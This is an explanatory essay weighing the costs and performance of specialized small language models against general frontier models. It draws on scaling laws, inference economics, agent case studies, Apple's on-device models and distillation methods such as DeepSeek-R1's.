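# Specialized models or one general model: what the economics of AI favor

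## Model size, model breadth and the two sides of the argument

A large language model is an AI system that produces text or computer code in response to a request. The best-known ones, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are generalists. Their developers train a single model for many kinds of task, so a law firm, a hospital and a student can all use the same one. A company can instead train a model, or retrain an existing one, to do well in one field or on one set of tasks. Since 2023 companies have tried such specialist models in finance, law, programming and mathematics, but people who build and buy AI still disagree about which kind is more economical.

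The answer could also affect how artificial general intelligence (AGI) first appears. AGI is a system able to do the cognitive tasks people routinely do. It could be one model or a "patchwork", a network of agents none of which can do all of these tasks alone.

### How developers make a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This computation uses the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference. The computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used to process it, and the machine has to hold all the parameters in memory. Google's documentation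 lists a memory requirement of 17.5 to 69.9 gigabytes for a model with 31 billion parameters, depending on how precisely the machine stores each parameter.

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the model over a very large body of general text and adjust its parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. They track progress by the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

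All training after that is called post-training. In fine-tuning, developers continue training an existing model, called the base model, on examples of a particular task or field. The examples may come from people or from a stronger model. Using a stronger model's examples is called distillation. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to each layer. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of parameters to train by a factor of 10,000 and added no delay at inference.

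Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. This method works best where a computer can check the result, as in programming and much of mathematics.

Outsiders can do all of this only with access to the model's parameters, or weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run and retrain the model. Customers of a closed model use it through the developer's service, on the developer's terms.

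### Size and breadth

Arguments about specialized models often combine the question of how many parameters a model has with the question of how many kinds of task it can do. Researchers know more about the first question. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation spent on training. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives their exponent for parameters as about 0.076. With enough data, a model ten times larger has a loss about 16 percent lower. The same law can also support the case for small models, since a model a tenth of the size has a loss only about 19 percent higher and needs about a tenth of the computation per token.

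Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should train very large models on fairly little data. Later researchers found that parameters and training tokens should grow roughly in proportion, and that many existing models were too big for their training data. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), which covers both findings, explains that developers who expect heavy use may train an even smaller model on far more tokens than the proportional rule suggests, because they pay for training once but for inference on every request.

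These laws concern size and average performance on general text. They don't determine how broad a model should be. Both broad and narrow models exist in large and small sizes.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a large, general model with 2.8 trillion parameters that works on code, office tasks and images. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) described it in July as the largest open-weight model to date. The evaluator Artificial Analysis then ranked it third in overall intelligence, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its price was a third of Fable 5's. A company that moved its work from Fable 5 to Kimi K3 would have saved money without switching to a specialized model.

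A small model here means one that runs on an ordinary consumer device, which the Nvidia position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) put at roughly under 10 billion parameters. Small models can also be general. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 in four sizes, which The Next Web (2026) reported were meant for everything from smartphones to workstations. The two smallest use an effective 2 billion and 4 billion parameters at inference. According to Google's *Gemma 4*, they run offline on a phone and accept text, images and speech, and the whole family was trained on more than 140 languages.

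FunctionGemma, which Google released in December 2025, is a small, specialized model with 270 million parameters. It turns requests such as "turn on the flashlight" into commands a phone can execute. Google's *FunctionGemma* reports that fine-tuning on such commands raised accuracy from 58 to 85 percent, which still leaves about one command in seven wrong. Developers can have the model pass harder requests to a larger general model. This is a simple form of routing, which means choosing a model for each request.

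OpenAI's o1-ioi is an example of a large specialized model. OpenAI built it to compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, starting from o1, then its frontier model (one of the most capable general models at a given date). OpenAI has not published o1's parameter count, but the model is presumably too large to run on a phone. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two additions to o1. Engineers first gave the model more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then wrote a procedure that sampled 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped the programs whose outputs agreed on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 solutions.

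On the contest site Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1673. Specialized training raised it to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. Three quarters of the gain therefore came from the harness, the software around the model, and a quarter from the training. Reports of a specialist's success often give a single score for both, which makes it hard to tell how much the training helped.

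### The argument for specialists

On this view, most requests are narrow and repeated, so a buyer who pays for a broad model on each one wastes money. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a processor for language models, gives three examples. A guard model assigns each message to one of a fixed set of labels. A draft model guesses the next few tokens of one particular larger model. An agent, a program in which a model uses tools to work through a task, usually needs one tool call in a fixed format at each step. A generalist model used for any of these jobs has hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters so that it can handle many other kinds of requests, which the job never involves.

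In an interview for Newsweek's *Bigger AI models aren't always better* (Mills, 2026), Shane Eleniak, chief product officer of the broadband company Calix, compared choosing between a general and a specialized model to choosing between a capable generalist mechanic with the manuals and one trained to make the repair in question. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out that a company usually has to pay to train a specialist model, whereas a mechanic arrives already trained.

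*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) turns the idea into a formula. The best model is the one that maximizes

*P*(*M*) / (*E*(*M*) + λ*C*(*M*)),

where *P* is performance in the field, *E* the energy the model uses over its lifetime, *C* its economic cost and λ a weight for the conditions of use. The accompanying argument asks for expert-level performance in the field, but the formula itself has no minimum. A model that scores 50 at a cost of 1 beats a model that scores 90 at a cost of 10, even if every score below 80 is useless to the buyer. For work with a standard to meet, it makes more sense to look for the cheapest model that meets it.

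A broad model also takes less computation to run than its parameter count suggests. Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. NVIDIA's page for the model lists 104 billion active parameters, which is under 4 percent of the total but still 385 times as many as FunctionGemma has in all. The operator saves most of the computation but must still keep all the parameters in memory. At the lowest rate of memory per parameter in Google's documentation, that takes about 1.6 terabytes, or some twenty data-center chips with 80 gigabytes each.

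Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a different argument, about quality, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They hold that a system with limited resources does better at one task if it doesn't have to spend them on others. Training on several tasks at once can cause "negative transfer", where the tasks compete for the same parameters or pull them in opposite directions. Their main example of successful specialization is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. The theorem is weak support because it averages over all possible problems, while the tasks people pay for have a lot in common. Only experiments can show how much breadth reduces quality.

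One such experiment is *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from DatologyAI. The team trained models on chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens of data for each field. Some models got the field's data only in fine-tuning, after pretraining on general text. Others also got it during pretraining, as a small share of the text. On proofs, a model with 1 billion parameters and the early data beat one with 3 billion and only the late data. The early data closed 81 percent of the gap between the two sizes on music, but only 23 percent on chemistry. The team attributes the smaller gain to chemistry texts being closer to ordinary web text. So specialized training helps most in fields that general training data covers thinly. However, all of these models were fine-tuned and were far smaller than frontier models, so the experiment compares ways of building a specialist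 and doesn't test the best general models.

### The argument for generalists

People who expect generalists to win often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers kept building their own knowledge of a field into their systems. This helped at first, but progress stalled, and simpler approaches that applied search and learning with much more computation overtook these systems. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. He describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

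The essay is about methods and contains no claim that one model should do everything. The chess program that beat Kasparov could only play chess. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson as one about methods. They argue that as computation grows, builders of a protein model need to know less about proteins, but the model still gains from training on proteins alone.

Still, I think it would be too quick to call the essay irrelevant.

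Many specialists depend on the kind of human design that Sutton warned about, as o1-ioi clearly did. OpenAI's next general model, o3, had more reinforcement learning and no hand-written contest strategy. Its Codeforces rating was 2724, against 2214 for o1-ioi. On the 2024 olympiad problems, with 50 submissions each, o1-ioi scored 213 points and o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal line of about 360. During training, o3 developed its own checking method, often writing a slow but simple program and comparing the results with those of its fast one. These scores show a newer generalist overtaking an older specialist, but they don't include prices. o3 also had much more training, and the scores don't show how a specialist would have done with the same amount.

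The second argument is that skills carry over between fields. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o3 also improved on o1 by 22.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, again without a special strategy. But both tasks are kinds of programming, so the result is little evidence of whether practice in mathematics makes a model better at contracts.

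The developer of a generalist can also spread the cost of training over all its users. *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026), a study of vision models, compares generalists, which are pretrained once and reused everywhere, with specialists, which need a separate training run for each place where they will work. The specialists could be smaller, however, and some outperformed generalists that needed four times the computation at inference. With enough use, the computation the specialists saved at inference offset the computation used to train them.

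Open weights weaken this third argument. A company that starts from Kimi K3 or Gemma gets the expensive general training free and pays only for what it adds. Google says developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Gemma. Developers can also plan to share general training among several specialists. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) describes training one model on general data, then splitting it into several and training each further on its own field. The resulting models matched others that cost twice as much to run. These specialists owe much of their ability to general training, so their success supports both sides of the argument.

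### Cost and the length of a lead

Whether a specialized model saves money depends on how much a company uses it and for how long. If the model costs an extra *F* to build and saves *s* per token, a company running *v* tokens a month recovers the extra cost after *F*/(*sv*) months. In the DatologyAI comparison, the smaller model broke even after about 1 trillion tokens of inference. At 100 billion tokens a month, that would take ten months. If a better or cheaper general model came out in the sixth month, the company might do best to switch and write off the cost it had not yet recovered.

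A specialized model can also be worth buying because it performs better, and then the length of its lead matters even more. The lead of o1-ioi was short. It competed in the 2024 olympiad, and OpenAI published o3's higher scores in February 2025. But a later specialist also did well in the contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) presents Ultra-CC, a model trained specifically for the 2026 olympiad, which surpassed the highest human score. A buyer would want to know how such a model compares with the best general model of the same month at the same cost, rather than with a human champion, and how long any lead would last.

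## What a small model saves: Nvidia's case for small models in agents

An agent may call a language model dozens of times to finish one job. It works out what the user wants, picks a tool, fills in the tool's arguments, checks the result and writes a reply. Many developers send all of these calls to one large general model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a June 2025 paper by Peter Belcak of Nvidia and seven co-authors, argues that small models should handle most of them. The cost argument for specialists should be strongest here, because the calls are frequent, narrow and similar.

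### The three claims

Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that runs on a consumer device fast enough to serve one user's agent. Their limit of 10 billion parameters applies to 2025 and will rise as devices improve.

Nvidia's paper "Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" claims that small models are powerful enough for the work in agents, better suited to it, and "necessarily more economical" for the vast majority of it.

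Nvidia's evidence that small models are capable comes from benchmarks. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on commonsense reasoning and code while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. Since Phi-2 is a generalist and xLAM is a specialist, these results support using both kinds of small model.

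The argument that small models suit agents starts from how developers build agents. They write long prompts that confine a general model to a small part of what it can do, and their code must parse its output. A model trained to produce only one format should break that format less often. Each call also leaves a prompt and an answer that the developer can later use as a training example.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters involves 10 to 30 times as much delay, energy and computation as serving one with 7 billion. The larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters, so the estimate mostly reflects the difference in size.

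Nvidia has a commercial interest in the subject. The paper's examples include two of Nvidia's own model families, Nemotron-H and Hymba, and it cites the company's Dynamo and ChatRTX software as signs that small models are getting easier to run. Nvidia's project page includes a note that the views are the authors' own. Nvidia also has an interest on the other side, because it sells chips to the large data centers. The paper questions the $57 billion spent on those data centers in 2024, when the market for model access was worth $5.6 billion.

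The paper also describes how to convert an existing agent to small models in six steps. The developer logs every model call except those that converse with the user. After collecting 10,000 to 100,000 examples, the developer removes personal and confidential data, then uses clustering software to group similar requests. For each group, the developer picks a candidate small model and fine-tunes it on the group's examples, possibly using the large model's answers as the target. Finally, the developer retrains the models as usage changes. The procedure has no explicit step for checking each new specialist against the model it replaces.

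An appendix estimates the share of model calls that small specialized models could take over in three open-source agents: 60 percent for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40 percent for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70 percent for Cradle, which operates a computer from screenshots. These estimates are based on what each agent uses its model for, and no replacement was tested. They are also shares of calls, which can differ a lot from shares of cost. If the replaceable 60 percent of calls make up only 30 percent of the bill, moving them to a model at a tenth of the price saves 27 percent of the bill, rather than the 54 percent the call count would suggest.

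### What sets the cost of a token

To produce a token, a chip does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. It also has to read those parameters from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, combines the two for the simplest case, a model on one chip answering short prompts. The time to produce one token for each of *b* requests at once is

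max( *pN*/*B* , 2*Nb*/*C* ),

where *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes that each one occupies, *B* the bytes the chip reads per second and *C* the operations it performs per second. The first term is the reading time and the second the arithmetic. Dividing by *b* gives the chip time per token, and so the cost.

Nvidia's H100 chip reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and performs about 990 trillion operations a second at two bytes per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each token requires 4.8 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.016 milliseconds of arithmetic per request. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time. Batching lets about 300 requests share each reading before arithmetic becomes the limit, and up to that point each new request lowers the cost per token for all of them.

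In this simple case cost is proportional to size. Once a model needs several chips, neither its cost nor its delay per token stays proportional to its size. Erdil finds that the delay grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count, so a model a tenth of the size is about three times faster. In 2024 the hosting company Fireworks charged 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B and served it at about 400 tokens a second. It charged 90 cents for Llama 3 70B and served it at about 150 tokens a second. The larger model had almost nine times as many parameters, but it cost four and a half times as much and ran a bit over a third as fast.

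A mixture of experts weakens the link further, because the amount of arithmetic depends only on the active parameters. Suppose each token uses one expert in ten, chosen at random. Serving a single request then requires reading a tenth of the experts from memory, but serving a batch of 50 requires reading 99.5 percent of them (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The 50 requests share those reads, so a provider with enough users pays mainly for the active parameters. A company with few users still has to buy or rent memory for the whole model.

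Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured the effect on a single H100 using two models. Llama 3.1 8B is a dense model, which uses all its 8 billion parameters for every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion. At full load, with one byte per parameter, a million output tokens cost $0.24 on the dense model and $0.21 on the mixture of experts. With two bytes per parameter, the dense model was cheaper, at $0.31 compared with $0.36. This is one pair of models and the gaps are small, but it shows that a smaller model isn't "necessarily" cheaper to serve.

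The saving also depends on how many tokens the model generates. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) estimates compute as two operations per active parameter for each token generated. By that measure, a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons for 10,000 tokens uses as much compute as a 70-billion-parameter model that answers in 1,000. Belcak and colleagues suggest letting a small model reason for longer when it falls short of a large one, but the extra tokens use up part of the saving.

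### The cost of an idle machine

Batching requires simultaneous requests. The provider of a general model can pool requests from all its customers, but a company that runs its own specialized model can batch only the requests it generates itself. Belcak and colleagues accept this as a valid objection and write that "the jury is still out", but they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to weaken it.

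Idle time raises the cost of each token, as some invented figures show. A machine that rents for $3 an hour and can produce 7.2 million tokens an hour costs $0.42 per million tokens at full load. At 5 percent load, it produces 360,000 tokens for the same $3, or $8.33 per million. If a hosted general model cost $2 per million tokens, a company would need to keep its own machine about 21 percent busy to match that price.

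Patil's measurements show the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B cost $0.31 per million output tokens at full load and $7.60 at one request a second. One request a second is 86,400 a day, which would be a lot for most companies' internal tools. Full load was also too slow for interactive use, because users waited seconds for the first token. When 99 percent of requests had to receive their first token within 0.3 seconds, the lowest cost was $0.37 per million output tokens, at 25 requests a second.

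The list price of Gemini 3.1 Pro was $12 per million output tokens, so even the nearly idle machine looked cheaper. But the $7.60 applies only if someone else rents the machine's second chip. A company that had to pay for both would spend $15.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also much more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, and a buyer whose task suits Llama would compare it with a cheap hosted model.

That choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement about running models in-house. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) calculates that a $2,000 RTX 5090 graphics card running Magistral Small pays for itself in 0.4 to 3 months. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates about 24 years (8,772 days) for the same card at a million tokens a day. The first paper assumes full use, 95 million tokens a month, and even its 3-month payback implies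 savings of about $7 per million tokens. The 24-year payback implies savings of about 23 cents per million at the same card price. The two calculations differ by a factor of about three in volume and thirty in the price of the alternative.

A company can avoid some of the idle time. It can pay a hosting company by the token, which makes the host responsible for keeping the machine busy. It can fine-tune several specialists with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the base model unchanged, so one copy in memory serves them all. Or it can run the model on hardware its users already own.

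### When a specialist pays for itself

The saving on each call has to cover upkeep as well as the building cost. If *V* is the number of calls while the specialist stays ahead, it pays for itself when

*V* × (cost of a generalist call − cost of a specialist call) > building cost + upkeep.

Upkeep includes retraining, monitoring and the engineers' time, which published comparisons of inference costs often omit.

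In another invented case, a generalist call costs $0.02, a specialist call costs $0.002, and the company spends $90,000 on building and maintaining the specialist over six months. Each specialist call saves $0.018, so the company needs 5 million calls to break even in that time, or about 27,000 a day. If the generalist's price halves, each call saves only $0.008 and the company needs 11.25 million. Cutting the specialist's price has a much smaller effect. Even if its calls were free, the company would still need 4.5 million at the generalist's original price.

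The price cut can also come halfway through the project. A company that planned for exactly 5 million calls has saved $45,000 after three months. If the generalist's price then halves, the company saves only $20,000 on the other 2.5 million calls, and the project ends $25,000 short.

The calculation should also include mistakes. If the specialist gets one more call in a hundred wrong and each error costs $1 to fix, that adds a cent per call, which is more than half of the original saving and more than the entire saving after the price cut.

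### Whether a narrow task needs broad judgment

Daniel Miessler, who writes about security and AI, disputes the size of that error term. In *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones* (2026; "SOTA" means state of the art), he says that labeling emails, writing reports and processing security events only look like narrow tasks. In his view, a smarter and more experienced person does each of them better because the decisions draw on general life experience. For example, an email with a supplier's new bank details might be routine or fraudulent, and knowing the company's labels isn't enough to tell which.

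Miessler expects companies to use smaller, cheaper versions of the best general models and to supply the relevant documents with each request. So he accepts small models but rejects specialized ones. He argues from an analogy with human workers and reports no measurements.

Belcak and colleagues had already answered a more technical form of this objection. Some research suggests that large models have a "semantic hub", a shared internal representation that connects knowledge across languages and kinds of data, and that small models are too small to have one. Belcak and colleagues reply that such a hub helps only with complex inputs. They argue that agents break complex problems into subtasks so simple that general understanding adds little, and that fine-tuning can make a small model reliable on each of them.

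The reply is convincing for a call that turns "dim the lamp to 50 percent" into a command. It is less convincing for the email, since there's no obvious way to break "is this message suspicious?" into parts that need no judgment. An engineer also has to break the task down in advance, or a capable model has to do it at the time. The paper's appendix leaves planning, debugging and unexpected errors mostly to large models. The disagreement comes down to whether a developer can know in advance what a call will require. A log of past calls covers the common cases well, but a generalist may be worth its price in the rare ones, and an average score can hide how a model does on those.

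The authors invited critiques and promised to publish them. As of January 2026, Nvidia's correspondence page held one letter, from July 2025, and a notice about a backlog. The letter's writer, Alexei Novikov, was sympathetic but pointed out that some people see large reasoning models as a replacement for carefully built chains of steps, and that many financial institutions can't send personal data or banking secrets to an outside service. Belcak agreed that these were good points and added that small models can also reason within specialized tasks. Neither the letter nor the reply mentions Miessler's objection.

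### Tests in working agents

Two studies from October 2026 applied the argument to systems already in use. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Wactorz, an open-source agent that controls household devices. Wactorz calls a model for five tasks: sorting the user's requests, classifying those about managing the home system, turning commands into device actions, planning automations and writing the code for them. The team scored each model on 280 cases from a household and an office. Nvidia supplied the computers through an academic grant.

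| Kind of call | Best model under 10 billion parameters | Best local model of any size | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting requests | 91.7% | 91.7% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Classifying home-system requests | 96.4% | 96.4% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Controlling devices | 81.9% | 95.7% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| Planning automations | 52.0% | 88.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Writing code | 80.0% | 84.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

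The best all-round local model, Gemma 4 26B, did about as well as both hosted Claude models on everything except code. On device control, Sonnet 5 did better in all five cases where the two models' results differed, but the test was too small to show whether one is better. Gemma has 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active, which puts it above Belcak and colleagues' limit for a small model. Models within the limit did about as well as the larger ones on the two sorting tasks and much worse on the rest. None of the nine models was fine-tuned for this agent, so the study is evidence about small and mid-sized general models.

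The expensive calls were fairly easy. Device control took 81 percent of the spending on hosted models because each prompt listed every device in the building and averaged 28,000 tokens. The team then ran the live system on 46 requests, and a person judged the results. When Sonnet 5 handled every call, 40 requests succeeded at a cost of $2.47. When Sonnet 5 only planned and wrote code, 39 succeeded at a cost of $0.70, 28 percent as much. With local models alone, 36 succeeded. These costs exclude the local computer and its electricity.

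Moving everything from Sonnet 5 to Haiku 4.5, a cheaper general model from the same company, would have been much simpler and saved nearly as much. On the 280 cases, that change cut spending by 75 percent and lowered accuracy from 95.4 to 89.6 percent. Keeping Sonnet 5 for planning and code and running the rest locally cut spending by 82 percent and lowered accuracy to 93.9 percent. The mixed system is clearly more accurate, but its extra savings have to cover the cost of a machine to run the local models.

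Kasnesis and colleagues also found errors that a single score wouldn't show. When asked to operate a device that the building didn't have, Gemma 4 E2B issued a command anyway in 87 percent of cases. Qwen3.5 0.8B never made this mistake, but only because it answered every device request with an empty list. Restricting the models to valid device names wouldn't have prevented most of the wrong commands, since 53 of the 70 named a real device other than the one the user meant.

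Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, tested a specialist model for Wang's own system, which finds caregivers for home-care shifts. For each shift, the system makes up to 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about whom to contact. It used GPT-5.4-nano, a cheap hosted generalist. To make the specialist, Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 11,621 of the system's recorded decisions.

Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B gave unusable output in 23 percent of cases. After fine-tuning, it gave none and matched the recorded decisions 91 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, rerun on its own old prompts, repeated its earlier decisions only 73 percent of the time. A professional scheduler, who didn't know which model had made which decision, preferred the fine-tuned model's decision in 48 of the 77 cases where it differed from the record. However, the fine-tuned model approved 27 percent of the caregivers whom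 the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 20 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

The specialist was about seven times cheaper and two and a half times faster, though GPT-5.4-nano ran at a high reasoning setting, which slows it down. A thousand decisions cost between $1.90 and $7.70 on GPT-5.4-nano, depending on how much of the prompt the provider had cached, and $0.19 to $0.38 on the specialist when its machine ran at full capacity. The saving is modest in dollars, between $1,500 and $7,500 per million decisions. A project that cost $90,000 would need at least 12 million decisions to break even, and perhaps 60 million. These savings are estimates from replayed data, because Wang had not yet put the specialist into service.

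Wang adds that the conversion procedure should start only once the task has stopped changing. An early version of the agent approved 2 of 49 candidates, and a one-line change to the prompt raised that to 40. With a fine-tuned model, each such correction would have required another round of training.

Developers can also adapt the agent software to a small model. *EffGen* (Srivastaya, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes agent software built for small models. Yingyan Celine Lin co-wrote both this paper and the Nvidia one. Across 13 benchmarks, automatically improving the prompts raised results by 11.2 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 2.4 percent for one with 32 billion. Sorting tasks by complexity helped the larger model more, raising its results by 7.9 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the smaller one. The paper's main comparison is with other agent software,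 so it doesn't show how close small models come to frontier models. But it does suggest that some of the small models' failures come from prompts that developers wrote for larger ones.

### Delay and privacy: Apple's on-device models

A model on the user's own device avoids the idle-machine problem, because the user has already paid for the hardware. It also works without a network and keeps personal data on the device. Some companies make a similar case for running small models on equipment outside the data center. Calix, the broadband company whose product chief Mills interviewed, wants to use them to diagnose network faults near where the data is produced. Calix has released an open-weight model for communications work and plans narrower ones for 2027.

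A phone usually serves one request at a time, so it gets no benefit from batching, and its speed depends mostly on how fast it can read the model. A model with 3 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 6 gigabytes. If a phone reads 60 gigabytes a second, it can generate at most 10 tokens a second with that model. At two bits per parameter, the model fills 0.75 gigabytes and the limit rises to 80 tokens a second.

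Apple has done roughly this. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* describes its 2025 on-device model, which stored most parameters in two bits and used low-rank adapters. The phone can keep one general model and add a small adapter for a job such as summarizing notifications, so it has several specialized models in little more memory than one needs. Of the arrangements discussed here, this one is closest to what Belcak and colleagues recommend.

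Apple's next generation of models relied more on large general models. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that the next Apple models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. They did not disclose the terms. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

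In June Apple presented five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". According to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, Apple trained the cloud models on its own data, rather than using Gemini itself, and then refined them with data from Google's frontier models, which is a form of distillation. Three of the five models run on servers. The most capable of these is for complex reasoning and tool use, and it runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud under Apple's privacy controls.

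The other two run on the device. AFM 3 Core is a dense model with 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion and needs Apple's most capable chips. All its parameters are kept in flash storage, which is plentiful but too slow to read for every token. The model therefore loads a set of experts into working memory for each prompt and only occasionally changes them. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active, depending on the task. Apple presents this as an alternative to managing a collection of smaller models. It mentions task adapters only for its image model, so it's unclear how much the text models still rely on them.

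Apple's published evaluations mostly compare the new models with its own older products. Its graders preferred AFM 3 Core to the 2025 model on 45.6 percent of text prompts and the older model on 23.3 percent. For dictation, they preferred Core Advanced, with only 1 billion parameters active, to the previous system by 44.7 percent to 17.6 percent. Neither result compares the models with a frontier model or with a specialist for the same job.

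Apple released the new Siri to the public with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026 (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026). Viticci (*iOS and iPadOS 27*, 2026) counts this as a two-year delay. He found Siri's models far behind the frontier and would not use it instead of ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple question. He still called it "a breath of fresh air", because it comes with the phone, can draw on the user's personal context and can act inside the user's apps.

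## Small models trained on a large model's outputs: DeepSeek-R1

A small model needs good examples to do a narrow job well, and having people write them is slow and expensive. Many developers therefore use a stronger model's outputs, as Apple did with Google's. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student. In the best-known case, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models in January 2025 on about 800,000 examples, most of them made with its large reasoning model R1. Even the smallest student then scored higher than GPT-4o on contest mathematics.

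### How a student learns from a teacher

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to match both a large network's probabilities and the correct answers. They used the probabilities because those given to wrong answers contain information that the correct label leaves out. For example, a network that recognizes a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still a much higher one than "carrot".

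A network computes a score *z* for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 1 for carrot. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 99.7, 0.25 and 0.01 percent, and a student would learn almost nothing from the last two. At a temperature of 5 they become 68, 21 and 11 percent. The student trains at the same high temperature and minimizes

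−*T*² Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ − *w* log *q*(correct),

where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. The second term uses a temperature of 1 and rewards the correct answer, usually with a small weight *w*. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's effect on the parameters by a factor of *T*², so multiplying by *T*² keeps the two terms in balance.

On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. A small network trained to match the large one's probabilities made 74. Hinton and colleagues then repeated the training with every 3 removed from the small network's examples. The resulting network answered "3" too rarely, but after they corrected for this, using the test itself to set the correction, it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for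 images of other digits.

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training a student to match its teacher's probabilities is therefore simplest when the two share a vocabulary, and the developer needs the teacher's probabilities at every position.

A developer without them can fine-tune the student on the teacher's written answers. This works even with a closed model, since the developer needs only its answers. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes the main drawback, which is that the student practices only on situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has seen no examples of how to recover, so it makes more mistakes. Long answers make this worse. The answers in DeepSeek's data average 5,355 tokens. At that length, a student that goes wrong once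 in a thousand tokens would complete only about one answer in 200 without a mistake.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. The token's reward is

log *p*(teacher) − log *p*(student).

If the student gives a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 1 percent, the token gets a reward of −3.9. Training then makes low-reward tokens less likely. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalized the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed naturally from the preceding text.

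Reinforcement learning also trains on the student's own attempts, but it usually gives one score for the whole attempt. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, compares the two methods on a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on a teacher's text. The model scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one chip). On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent and took 1,800 GPU hours. It also raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 tries from 90 to 93.3 percent, a difference of one problem. The GPU hours don't include training the teacher.

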